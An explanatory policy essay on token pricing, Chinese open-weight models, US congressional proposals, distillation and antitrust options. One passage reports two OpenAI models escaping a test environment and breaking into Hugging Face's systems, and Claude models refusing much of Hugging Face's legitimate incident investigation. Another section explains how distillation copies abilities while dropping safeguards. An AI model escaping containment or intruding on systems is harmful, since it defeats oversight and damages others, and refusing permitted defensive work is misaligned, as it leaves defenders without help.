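# Should US policy push frontier AI labs to sell cheap tokens?

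## How tokens are priced and what a commodity token market is

Companies that develop large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants, charge for their use by the token. A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, roughly three-quarters of an English word. The companies with the most capable models are called frontier labs. In the United States they are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they earn most from premium models. Chinese developers have taken much of the market for cheaper models that handle routine work well enough. During 2026 this split raised the question in Washington of whether the government should pay, require or pressure the American labs to compete in the market for cheaper models, and whether it should try to lower the price of running AI more generally.

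Much of the disagreement comes down to what it costs to produce a token and whether a buyer can swap one company's tokens for another's.

### What a buyer pays for

Inference, or serving, means running a trained model to answer requests. A provider publishes a list price per million tokens, with one rate for input (the text the customer sends) and a higher one for output (the text the model writes). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists rates of $8 for input and $40 for output for the company's most capable generally available model. A third rate, $0.20, applies to cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and kept in memory.

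The cached rate often determines the size of the bill. A growing share of use comes from agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one job and resend the earlier instructions, files and results at every step. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers reach models from dozens of labs through one connection. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a person's, and that 99% of the agents' tokens were input. At Fable's rates, a request of that size costs about 72 cents if none of the input is in the cache. If nine-tenths of it is, the cost drops to about 12 cents with no change in the list price, leaving aside the charge for first storing the text.

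### Developing a model and serving it

Before a lab can sell tokens, it has to train a model by adjusting billions or trillions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. Training is a fixed cost, meaning it stays the same however many tokens the lab sells. Serving costs (chips, power, operations) rise with every request.

Ben Thompson illustrates the distinction with figures in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, published in his business newsletter Stratechery in July 2026. If a company spends 50 cents to generate the tokens that bring in a dollar, its serving costs are $50 million on revenue of $100 million and $50,000 on revenue of $100,000. If it also spent $1 million on research, that amount is the same in both cases. Older kinds of software had almost no serving costs, which is why people in the technology business are not used to thinking about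 them.

Gross margin is the revenue left after serving costs, and research, safety work and profit all have to come out of it. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the analyst Benedict Evans cited widely reported gross margins of 40–50% on inference. He added that the figure depends on how many years a company expects its chips to last, which outsiders don't know. The margin also excludes the cost of training the next model, which he said was far larger than revenue at the time.

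Two practices let a company avoid part of the fixed cost. One is to use an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can download, alter and run it. A business that hosts such a model pays to serve it but not to develop it. The other practice is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs to gain some of its abilities without repeating the research. The frontier labs' terms of service forbid competitors from doing this. Thompson thinks that Chinese labs do it anyway and gain a great deal from it, but that it would be a mistake to attribute all their success to it.

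### How a commodity price forms

A commodity is a good whose units are interchangeable, so buyers choose on price. Thompson explains how a commodity market works with an example of three suppliers, each able to make ten units. Supplier A's cost is $10 a unit, B's is $15 and C's is $20. At a price of $20, buyers want 25 units.

A and B can make only 20 units between them, so the buyers need C for the last five, and C will not sell below $20. Since every unit is the same, A and B can also charge $20, or slightly less to make sure they sell out. A sells ten units at a profit of $10 each, or $100 in total. B makes $50 on its ten units, and C breaks even on its five.

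That price doesn't include research spending or debt. C may have borrowed heavily to build its plant, but it can't add the interest to its price, because buyers have no reason to pay more for C's units than for anyone else's. C makes no operating profit, so it can't cover its fixed costs and eventually goes bankrupt. That leaves only 20 units on the market, and the price rises until A or B expands or a new producer enters.

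Whether a frontier lab could cover its enormous research bill therefore depends on which of the three suppliers it would be. Thompson expects it to be supplier A, because Anthropic and OpenAI serve models at any given level of ability months before their competitors do and spend those months making them cheaper to run. He doubts that Chinese models cost less to serve. In his account, American prices are high because computing capacity is scarce and demand for the best models exceeds supply, so the example would not describe the market until enough data centres were running.

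Evans is more pessimistic about the labs. He too expects the shortage to ease, but he thinks the trends then point to a low-margin infrastructure business, with the profits going to whoever builds on top of it. His closest comparison is mobile data, where traffic grew by several orders of magnitude and annual revenue reached a trillion dollars while the operators' share prices stayed flat. He grants that such analogies predict nothing. Who is right depends on how the labs' serving costs compare with their rivals', and neither writer had those figures.

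### Tokens differ, answers may not

Thompson himself raises an objection to any talk of a commodity token market, which is that tokens are not interchangeable. Current models reason at length before they answer, and the customer pays for the reasoning. One model may need twice as many tokens as another to reach the same answer. Models also differ in how they split text into tokens. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, from the software vendor eesel AI, cites Anthropic's figure that newer Claude models split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than older ones. Prices per million tokens are therefore not strictly comparable even within one company's range.

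If two models can each build the same simple web application, the buyer has no reason to care which one did. The useful comparison for such work is the cost per task, which is what the user pays for the completed job. It depends on the list price, the number of tokens used and how often the model fails and has to start again.

A model with much lower token prices can be only slightly cheaper per task. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30. K3 was therefore 40% cheaper on input and 50% cheaper on output. But when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran both models through the same set of tests, K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task and Sol cost $1.04, a difference of about 10%. Sol also scored slightly higher.

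K3 did less well against Sol in a later comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. By September OpenAI had cut Sol's list price to $4 and $20, and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, so the dollar figures are not directly comparable with July's. With both models at their maximum effort setting, K3 cost $2.00 a task and Sol $1.99. K3 wrote about 48,000 output tokens per task to Sol's 29,000, and Sol scored higher, 47 to 44. One setting down, Sol matched K3's score of 44 and cost $1.18 a task. Sol was therefore about 40% cheaper for the same measured quality, even though its list price was a third higher.

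A model with cheaper tokens can also cost more per task than another model from the same lab. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has half the list price of Fable 5.2. But Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that on a demanding coding test, Opus at its maximum setting averaged $12.82 a task, while Fable at a lower setting reached nearly the same score for $6.72. At its maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 a task and did worse than at the setting just below.

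Some Chinese models are cheap per task, although K3 is not. In Artificial Analysis's July tests, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, cost $0.32 a task and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.04, though both scored below K3. Shortly afterwards, the programmer Simon Willison highlighted a new version of DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash, which cost about $0.028 a task and scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, close to GLM-5.2's 51. Other models at that level cost around ten times as much.

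American companies also competed in this part of the market. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.21 a task in July and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost $0.26. Both scored 51, the same as GLM-5.2, which cost more per task. At least one frontier lab was therefore already selling cheap tokens without any push from the government, though its model still cost about seven times as much per task as DeepSeek's.

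### Kimi K3 and the politics of price

Moonshot AI, a company of roughly 300 people, released K3 in mid-July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open-weight model so far, and early assessments put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind the best American models, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Thezvi's *On Kimi K3* reports that Google's shares fell 4.4% on the day and Nvidia's more than 2%, and estimates that the model was at least four months behind the frontier, and more probably six. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand was so heavy. By September a dozen providers, including the American firms Together AI and DigitalOcean, were serving the model.

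K3 set off an argument about cheap tokens even though its output price was almost four times that of its predecessor, K2.6, which cost $4 per million tokens. It arrived when companies were already moving routine work to cheaper systems. Most corporate tasks, such as summarising documents or answering customers, do not need the best model on the market. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported one unnamed investor's guess that open models would eventually handle 95% of business queries. The shift was a concrete concern because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public on the strength of premium prices.

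The policy dispute began within days. Dean Ball, a former government adviser who had recently joined OpenAI, posted that K3 was a very good model but "very token hungry", so he was not sure it was cheap to run. He predicted that the Trump administration would discourage the use of Chinese models by having agencies issue vague warnings about them. He also recalled that many advocates of faster AI development had lobbied him, when he was in government, for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where startups could train models at public expense and then give them away. thezvi reprinted the post with the replies, one of which took it as a call to remove a cheaper competitor from the American market. Ball was describing what he expected the government to do, but many readers judged the post only by the fact that his employer stood to gain.

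Thompson proposed nearly the opposite, a law that would treat collecting training data as fair use under copyright and, in exchange, stop American labs from forbidding other American companies to distil their models.

### Who uses the cheap models

Most figures for the Chinese share of the market come from OpenRouter, which handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November 2026. Six of the nine most used models were Chinese and accounted for 111 trillion tokens, or 53%, while the other three were American and accounted for 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. The full Chinese share is probably higher, because these counts omit models below ninth place. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the following week, and that Chinese developers supplied 87% of open-weight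 use over the last eight weeks of the study. Multiplying the two gives Chinese open-weight models roughly two-thirds of OpenRouter's tokens.

Closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, still took nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. If they had about 22% of the tokens and 74% of the spending, the average closed-model token cost roughly ten times as much as the average open-weight one. Some of the tokens were also free. The consultancy Sinolytics traced one jump of about 150% in weekly tokens to free offers from Tencent and Nvidia.

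The average price of paid tokens on OpenRouter fell 84%, from $0.88 per million in early January to $0.14 in late November. OpenRouter's breakdown, as reported by 凤凰网科技, shows that most of the drop came from changes in what customers bought rather than from a price war. It attributes 33% of the fall to the reuse of cached input, 28% to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models, 16% to the rising share of input tokens, and about 3% to new models with lower launch prices.

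OpenRouter's count also covers only part of the market. Yicai Global points out that it leaves out sales through the developers' own services, sales through big cloud companies (such as a bank buying Claude through Amazon), consumer apps such as ChatGPT, and models that businesses run on their own machines. The first three omissions probably understate the American labs' share. The last understates the use of Chinese models, because companies can download them and run them in their own data centres. The figures are good evidence that developers who can switch freely among models send most of their volume to Chinese ones, but they don't reliably show anyone's share of the world market.

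The list prices below are the latest published as of early December 2026. The GPT-6 Astra price is calculated from Franzen's statement that Fable 5.2 costs 20% less.

| Model | Developer | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Price as of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | $10 | $50 | November 2026 | Franzen |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | $8 | $40 | November 2026 | Anthropic |
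| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | $4 | $20 | November 2026 | Franzen |
| Muse Wonder | Meta (US) | $4 | $20 | November 2026 | Franzen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI (US) | $4 | $20 | September 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | $3 | $15 | September 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | – | $0.28 | mid-2026 | Sinolytics |

K3 is priced just below the mid-priced American models. DeepSeek V4 Flash is far cheaper than all of them, with output tokens that cost less than a hundredth as much as Fable's.

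### Paying, obliging and exposing

A government could pay frontier labs to enter the market for cheap tokens, for example by offering OpenAI or Anthropic tax credits, purchase contracts or subsidised computing in return for low-priced models. Public money would then cover part of the cost for one of the three suppliers, and a lab that disliked the conditions could turn the offer down.

The government can also require labs to sell tokens cheaply, for example through a price cap or a licence condition that every lab offer a basic model at a set rate. The cost of serving the model doesn't change, so the lab has to absorb the difference.

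The government can instead leave the labs alone and expose them to cheaper rivals by funding other developers, allowing distillation, or keeping Chinese models legal and easy to use. Suppose a fourth supplier joins the market with ten units at $12. Buyers no longer need C, so the price falls below $20. It falls as low as $15, B's cost, if buyers want no more than 30 units at that price.

Paying frontier labs and exposing them to competition are easy to confuse, because both can involve large sums of public money. The federal data centre that lobbyists described to Ball would have been a vast subsidy for startups that give their models away. OpenAI and Anthropic would have received nothing from it and would have faced more competition. Most proposals so far would also help the makers of open-weight models, and would affect the frontier labs only through the customers they lose or the prices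 they have to cut.

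## The case for federal support of cheap American models

The main official case for federal support comes from Congress. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had spent seven months on it and had requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. The same day, their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, urged President Trump to promote cheaper American models.

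### What buyers want

The chairmen found that American companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance. They concluded that the United States has no competitive open-weight model "at the price and performance the market demands". *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Smalley also quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who expects companies and utilities to ignore security whenever another option costs less up front. If Montgomery is right, warnings about Chinese models won't change much until someone offers a cheap alternative.

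In announcing the *Joint Investigation Report*, the House Select Committee on China (2026) said the committees had examined whether American strategy keeps companies from having to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The administration holds a similar view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that developing more open-source AI in America was key to pushing back against China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

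American open-weight models already exist. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron, and Inkling from the startup Thinking Machines. The chairmen complain that these don't compete well enough. The OpenRouter figures fit that complaint, since Chinese developers supplied 87% of recent open-weight use there.

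These buyers also want more than a low price. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna already cost less per task than GLM-5.2, but a customer can't download Luna, retrain it on company records and run it on the company's own machines. A frontier lab that cut its prices to DeepSeek's level still wouldn't meet that demand. This is a large part of why the chairmen want to support open-weight developers, and why pushing the frontier labs to sell cheap tokens would not give them what they are asking for.

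### The Huawei precedent

The argument for acting early rests on a comparison with telecoms equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen see the same pattern in drones from the Chinese company DJI, which police departments, farmers and power companies had widely adopted by the time the government restricted new foreign models in December 2025.

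They think AI will be harder to remove. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without telling anyone where it came from. Tracing all those copies is much harder than finding a radio on a cell tower, and the House Homeland Security Committee estimates that replacing them can take months of work.

The comparison is weaker on cost than on tracing. A developer who reaches a Chinese model through a marketplace such as OpenRouter can switch to another model without replacing any hardware, though the product then needs testing again. Replacing a model built deep into a company's systems can take months of engineering, which is a real expense but much smaller than that of rebuilding a rural phone network. I think the difficulty of tracing copies is the more serious problem, and it is the most direct reason for record-keeping.

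The committees also recommend that, through an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. According to Reuters, the administration is considering a rule requiring companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models.

The chairmen also expect the cheap terms to end. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that has downloaded a model would keep its copy, so it would lose less at first than a company whose supplier stops shipping parts. But it wouldn't get later versions, which matters more the faster models improve.

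One of the chairmen's security arguments also applies to American models. In September an American frontier developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, maker of the GLM models, could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. The chairmen point out that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing. The same would be true of an equally capable American model with public weights.

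### Who pays to train a free model

If so many companies want a cheap open-weight model, it is odd that American developers haven't supplied a competitive one. The chairmen attribute this to Chinese developers, which they say run at heavy losses with state support. But open-weight developers in any country have trouble recovering their costs, which gives supporters of public funding an argument that doesn't depend on China.

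Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model and expects customers to use 1,000 trillion tokens, about five weeks of OpenRouter's entire traffic. To recover the training cost, it has to add 10 cents to the price of every million tokens. That is a large addition, since paid tokens on OpenRouter sold for an average of 14 cents per million in late November. A rival host that downloads the same model has no training cost to recover, so it can leave out the 10 cents. Unless the licence prevents this, the developer has to match the rival's price and absorb the training cost.

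Companies still publish model weights when they have another way to profit. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips that models run on. Public money could cover the cost of training where no such motive exists, and every host could then sell access to the model at close to the cost of serving it.

### Computing and contracts

The committees make 12 recommendations, by Smalley's count. The first group, headed "Build the American Alternative", centres on an American open-weight initiative. The chairmen asked Trump to give American companies that develop open-weight models access to federal computing, and to instruct government agencies to use those companies' products.

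Free machine time would lower the cost of developing a model but not the cost of serving it, so it would reduce prices only if it led to a model that would not otherwise exist, or brought one out sooner. Developers also might not pass the savings on to users. The administration could probably offer time on machines the government already owns under existing programmes, but Congress would have to fund new ones.

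The closest bill on computing, the CREATE AI Act, is meant to widen participation in AI research. It would establish a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource to give researchers computing power and data, and it has passed the full House Science Committee, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). But a startup that wants to train a commercial model for months might not qualify, or might get too little computing time to be useful.

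Steady federal orders could also lower a host's serving cost, because a host pays for its chips even when they are idle. If a server costs $10 an hour and can produce 20 million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost 50 cents at full load and $1.25 when the server is busy 40% of the time. The chairmen stress confidence, and expect private companies to trust American open-weight models more once agencies use them.

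The developer might see little of this money. An agency can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, or pay a cloud company to host it. The developer earns nothing from this use unless the agency also buys support, customisation or hosting from the developer. The president can tell agencies to prefer such models within existing budgets and procurement law, but a lasting preference or a dedicated fund would need legislation.

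The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, which would raise prices. Contractors who now use DeepSeek would have to switch, and would probably pay more until a comparable American model is available. Anyone who supports the committees' measures for the sake of cheap AI therefore has reason to want that model available before the ban takes effect.

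### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, had already introduced a narrower measure, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152), on 27 August 2026. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities*, the bill would have the Commerce Department support American open models and encourage their use.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would support American open models mostly through coordination and research. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the Commerce Department would identify barriers to the use of these models, work with companies and startups to remove them, and assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries. It would also publish a comparison of the two groups of models, covering adoption, cost, capabilities and performance.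 Evans's summary includes no grants, computing time or purchases.

Any effect on prices would be indirect. A developer might sell more if the department removed an obstacle to adoption, and buyers could use the published comparison to find a cheaper American model. The comparison could also embarrass its sponsors by promoting Chinese models, if those turned out to be much cheaper for the same quality.

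To qualify, a model must come from "U.S. persons", not from covered nations or entities those nations control. Evans's summary doesn't explain how this would apply to an American company that retrains a Chinese model, a practice the chairmen describe as a reason for concern. If such models qualified, the government could end up promoting Chinese technology under American names. If they didn't, some American startups would lose their cheapest starting point.

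The bill passed the House subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade on 1 September and went to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, its last reported step. AI legislation was moving slowly in general. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If the bill hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

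### Finance for AI exports

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants federal support on a larger scale, mostly for use abroad. In CSIS's *Tokenpolitik*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan describe tokens as the industrial output of data centres and power grids, and argue that the country best able to produce them will dominate the international system. They compare AI infrastructure to the Suez Canal. Britain opposed the canal's construction but bought Egypt's 44% stake in 1875.

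Price matters in their account too. Huawei can offer a government a package of data centres, chips, software, training and maintenance. A weaker chip may still be attractive in a developing economy if the package is affordable and the supplier already knows the national network.

Two federal agencies already finance American competitors to such packages. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) offers loans, loan guarantees and insurance for exports of American technology through its ExportAI initiative. The International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) finances projects in other countries, and reports that partner governments now ask for investment in AI data centres more than anything else. Jensen and Atalan want the DFC to fund power generation, cable landings and data centres in host countries, while EXIM backs the American firms that build them. They ask Congress to authorise this financing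 for several years at a time and to invest in training electricians, grid engineers and other workers.

Cheaper finance would lower the cost of a data centre, though perhaps by less than supporters hope. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion and repays it over five years, because the chips soon go out of date. At 9% interest, it pays about $257 million a year. A government guarantee that cut the rate to 6% would reduce this to about $237 million, a saving of 8%. Most of each payment goes towards the original loan, which the guarantee doesn't change.

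The savings would also go mainly to users abroad. American customers could benefit later if the new data centres eased the worldwide shortage of computing power. In the meantime, the projects would compete with American data centres for chips.

CSIS and the chairmen also disagree, at least implicitly, about what the United States needs to control. The chairmen object to Chinese models even when American companies run them. Jensen and Atalan care most about who builds and operates the infrastructure, and they note that many American businesses host their Chinese models on American platforms. By the CSIS standard, it is at least a partial success when Together AI serves Kimi K3, a Chinese model, from an American data centre.

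### What the frontier labs would get

None of these measures would oblige OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to sell cheaper tokens, and none would pay them on condition that they did.

| Measure | Who would receive what | Does it need Congress? | Effect on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal computing | Machine time for American open-weight developers | For new machines | Stronger competitors |
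| Federal purchasing | Orders for American open-weight developers and hosts | For new money or a lasting preference | Possible loss of government sales |
| Bar on Chinese models in federal contract work | Contractors' business for American suppliers | Not for every restriction, though a statute would last longer | Possible new customers |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Help from the Commerce Department for American open models | Yes | Help with any open models they publish |
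| Export finance | Loans, guarantees and insurance for American firms' projects abroad | For the multiyear funding CSIS wants | Possible support for projects abroad, with no price condition |

The frontier labs could still receive some support. Google has published the Gemma family of open-weight models, and OpenAI released an open-weight model called gpt-oss in 2025. Models like these could qualify for aid to open models, but the labs' premium products could not. Export finance is the most likely source of direct support for a closed-model lab, because CSIS wants to back American firms across the industry.

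The programme would therefore mostly fund the labs' rivals, who would put the same pressure on prices as the fourth supplier in the earlier example. OpenAI did cut the list price of GPT-5.6 Sol within about two months of K3's release, although falling serving costs could also explain the cut.

### Picking winners

A common objection to industrial policy is that officials are bad at choosing which companies deserve public money. Supporters of these measures can reply that a government has already intervened in this market. Montgomery accuses Beijing of using state policy and capital to kill competition, and Jensen and Atalan describe American firms as competing against Chinese industrial policy. On this view, if Washington stays out, Beijing will pick the winners. The strength of this reply depends on the evidence that state support explains the low Chinese prices.

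Supporters can also say that they are backing a type of model and leaving the choice of company to buyers. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter from July 2026, makes the related argument that American leadership should be judged by whether a strong open ecosystem spreads through every sector, which a single frontier model can't provide. Nvidia would gain from such an ecosystem because it sells the chips. But public weights do spread the benefit of a subsidy, because competitors can study the model, improve it and sell it for less than its developer does. They couldn't do any of this with a closed model built at public expense.

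This defence works better for the Evans bill than for federal computing. The Commerce Department can publish comparisons of every American open model, but a supercomputer has limited hours. Training a competitive model takes a large block of them, so officials would have to turn most applicants away. They could make the choice less arbitrary by awarding time in stages and requiring results before each renewal, or by holding an open competition with published tests, but they would still be choosing a few companies to train large models at public expense.

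## The case for lowering prices by opening the market

Several writers think cheap competitors would appear without public money, and want the government to remove the contracts and exclusive deals that hold those competitors back. If they are right, officials don't have to choose which companies to fund.

Opening the market can lower prices only if the industry has room for several developers. Some economists and antitrust scholars warn that AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry that one company can serve more cheaply than several could. They argue that an AI model, like a railway, is expensive to build but cheap to provide to one more customer. They also argue that a company with more users collects more data, which improves its model and attracts still more users. Goldstein and Salib (2026) set out these arguments in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* but reject the conclusion. The comparison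 with railways is weaker than it looks. If the reported gross margins of 40–50% are right, labs spend at least half of their inference revenue on serving customers, so each extra customer adds a substantial cost.

### Thompson's law on distillation

Thompson's proposed law would explicitly make collecting data to train a model fair use, the exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In return, the labs' terms of service could no longer forbid distillation, at least by American companies. The Treasury would pay nothing, but authors and publishers would lose a possible claim to compensation and get nothing for it.

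Distillation saves developers money when they begin reinforcement learning, a stage that follows training on a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A model that never solves a task has no success to learn from, which is known as the cold-start problem. Developers can get past it by collecting a stronger model's answers to the tasks and training their own model to imitate them. Their model then solves some of the tasks, and reinforcement learning can improve it further.

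The answers cost little compared with the training they replace. At Fable 5.2's list price, 100 billion output tokens cost $4 million. Suppose those answers let the open-weight developer in the earlier example train its model for $50 million instead of $100 million. Including the $4 million, the developer would need to recover 5.4 cents on every million tokens, down from 10 cents. Serving the model would cost the same, so users would benefit mainly if more developers decided a cheap model was worth training.

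Thompson mainly objects that the present rules hold back only American developers, who follow the frontier labs' terms. He believes Chinese labs ignore those terms. Some American startups then learn from the Chinese models instead. According to Stratechery, Thinking Machines used Chinese models to solve the cold-start problem for its own open-weight model. Thompson would rather let American developers learn directly from the frontier labs' models. He also doubts that anyone can stop distillation, since it consists of ordinary requests to a model, and he points out that the labs built their own models from other people's writing.

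Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped the Chinese labs. A White House official said that K3 was distilled from Anthropic's Fable 5 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, gives more credit to Chinese researchers' talent. If Rostoum is right, Thompson's law would help American startups less than he hopes, but it would also do less harm to the labs they copy.

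A ban on contract terms might not be enough to give startups access. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says that Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude in October 2026 and responded with technical defences. One defence stops users from editing conversation history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Thompson's proposed law, as he describes it, covers terms of service and wouldn't apply to such defences. A lab could also close a suspicious account without giving distillation as the reason. Congress could forbid these practices too, but telling labs whom they must serve and how would be a much larger intervention than voiding a contract clause.

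### What the labs could lose

One objection is that a lab has less reason to develop an expensive model if competitors can copy it cheaply. Ball makes a similar argument that open-weight models in general discourage investment.

Whether a lab recovers its investment in a model depends largely on how long rivals take to copy it. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on a model that earns $150 million a month after serving costs, until a rival's copy drives this margin to zero. If the copy appears after ten months, the lab earns $1.5 billion and makes a $500 million profit. If it appears after six months, the lab earns $900 million and loses $100 million. The lab breaks even at a little under seven months.

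Real gaps are already about that short. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. That gap already reflects whatever Chinese labs gain from distillation. The law would therefore harm the frontier labs further only if American startups copied them faster or better than Chinese labs do now. They might, since they could buy answers openly and in bulk.

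Thompson replies that he expects spending on inference to grow much faster than training costs, so once the labs have enough computing capacity, they can earn their money back at lower prices by selling more. He also expects them to remain the cheapest suppliers, like A in his commodity example. He adds that the labs collect data from their customers' use, which helps train the next model, and that their coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, keep customers from leaving.

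These are good reasons to think the frontier labs would survive, but the last one is also a reason prices might not fall as far. If customers stay with Claude Code out of habit, Anthropic has less need to match a cheaper rival. The argument about volume also requires a positive margin on each token. That depends on the labs being the cheapest suppliers, and nobody outside the labs can check whether they are.

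One compromise is to permit distillation only after a waiting period, much as an invention can be copied once its patent expires. A year would protect most of the lab's return in the example above. But a startup could get a Chinese model of similar ability in about six months, so it would probably keep using that one. A waiting period short enough to change the startup's choice would give the lab little protection.

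### Copying abilities without safeguards

A distilled model can pick up the original's abilities without its safeguards. Its developer chooses which tasks to send to the original and can discard every answer in which the original refuses to help. Any systems the lab uses to catch suspicious requests and close accounts run on the lab's computers, outside the model, so training on the model's answers doesn't copy them.

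Publishing the copy's weights makes the problem harder to correct. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a developer who releases weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Releasing the weights also makes Thompson's distinction between American and foreign companies hard to maintain, because a Chinese lab that couldn't distil Fable itself could download an American startup's distilled version the day it came out.

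Supporters of open models reply that refusals can hurt defenders. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to investigate, Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because the models' safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. The company turned to a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which helped it work out what had happened. Thompson cites the same incident and argues that defenders need the best models because attackers will have capable ones anyway.

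The incident is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that won't refuse them. It is weaker evidence for releasing such a model's weights, since a lab could instead relax its restrictions for verified security teams. Thompson would go further and loosen the cybersecurity restrictions on Fable and Sol in general. An attacker would value GLM-5.2 for the same reason Hugging Face did. Legal distillation would probably give attackers each new ability sooner. A gap of six months might shrink to three, for instance, leaving defenders half as long to repair their systems.

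The law could allow distillation and still require testing before release. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but would require all developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, whether or not they publish their weights. A startup could then distil Fable, but its model would have to pass the same tests as Anthropic's before release. The startup would have to spend money and time on testing, which would reduce its saving from distillation.

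### The Manhattan Institute's trade

Another route to cheap American models starts with the frontier labs. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose what they call a safe harbour for open weights. It would protect labs that cooperate with one another from antitrust liability if they meet certain conditions. It would not protect developers from liability for harm caused by their models.

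Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to refuse customers they suspected of distillation, those customers could accuse the labs of an illegal boycott. The safe harbour would let participating labs cooperate on safety and on preventing the theft and distillation of their most advanced models. In exchange, each lab that chose to participate would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once they had passed independent risk evaluations.

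The schedule matters because American labs now publish weights irregularly. A company building a product on an open model can't plan around a release that may never come, so it often starts with DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen. Once an American model was public, hosts such as Amazon and Together AI could compete to serve it, as they do now with Chinese models. The frontier labs would supply models for the cheap market without having to sell cheap tokens themselves. The effect on prices would depend on how good the released models were, and labs would have an incentive to release the weakest version that met the conditions.

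*Position* (2025), a paper on transparency in AI, makes a similar proposal but would require frontier labs to release small "analog" models. The Manhattan Institute's proposal is a voluntary bargain, so labs would have to want the protection enough to accept the terms.

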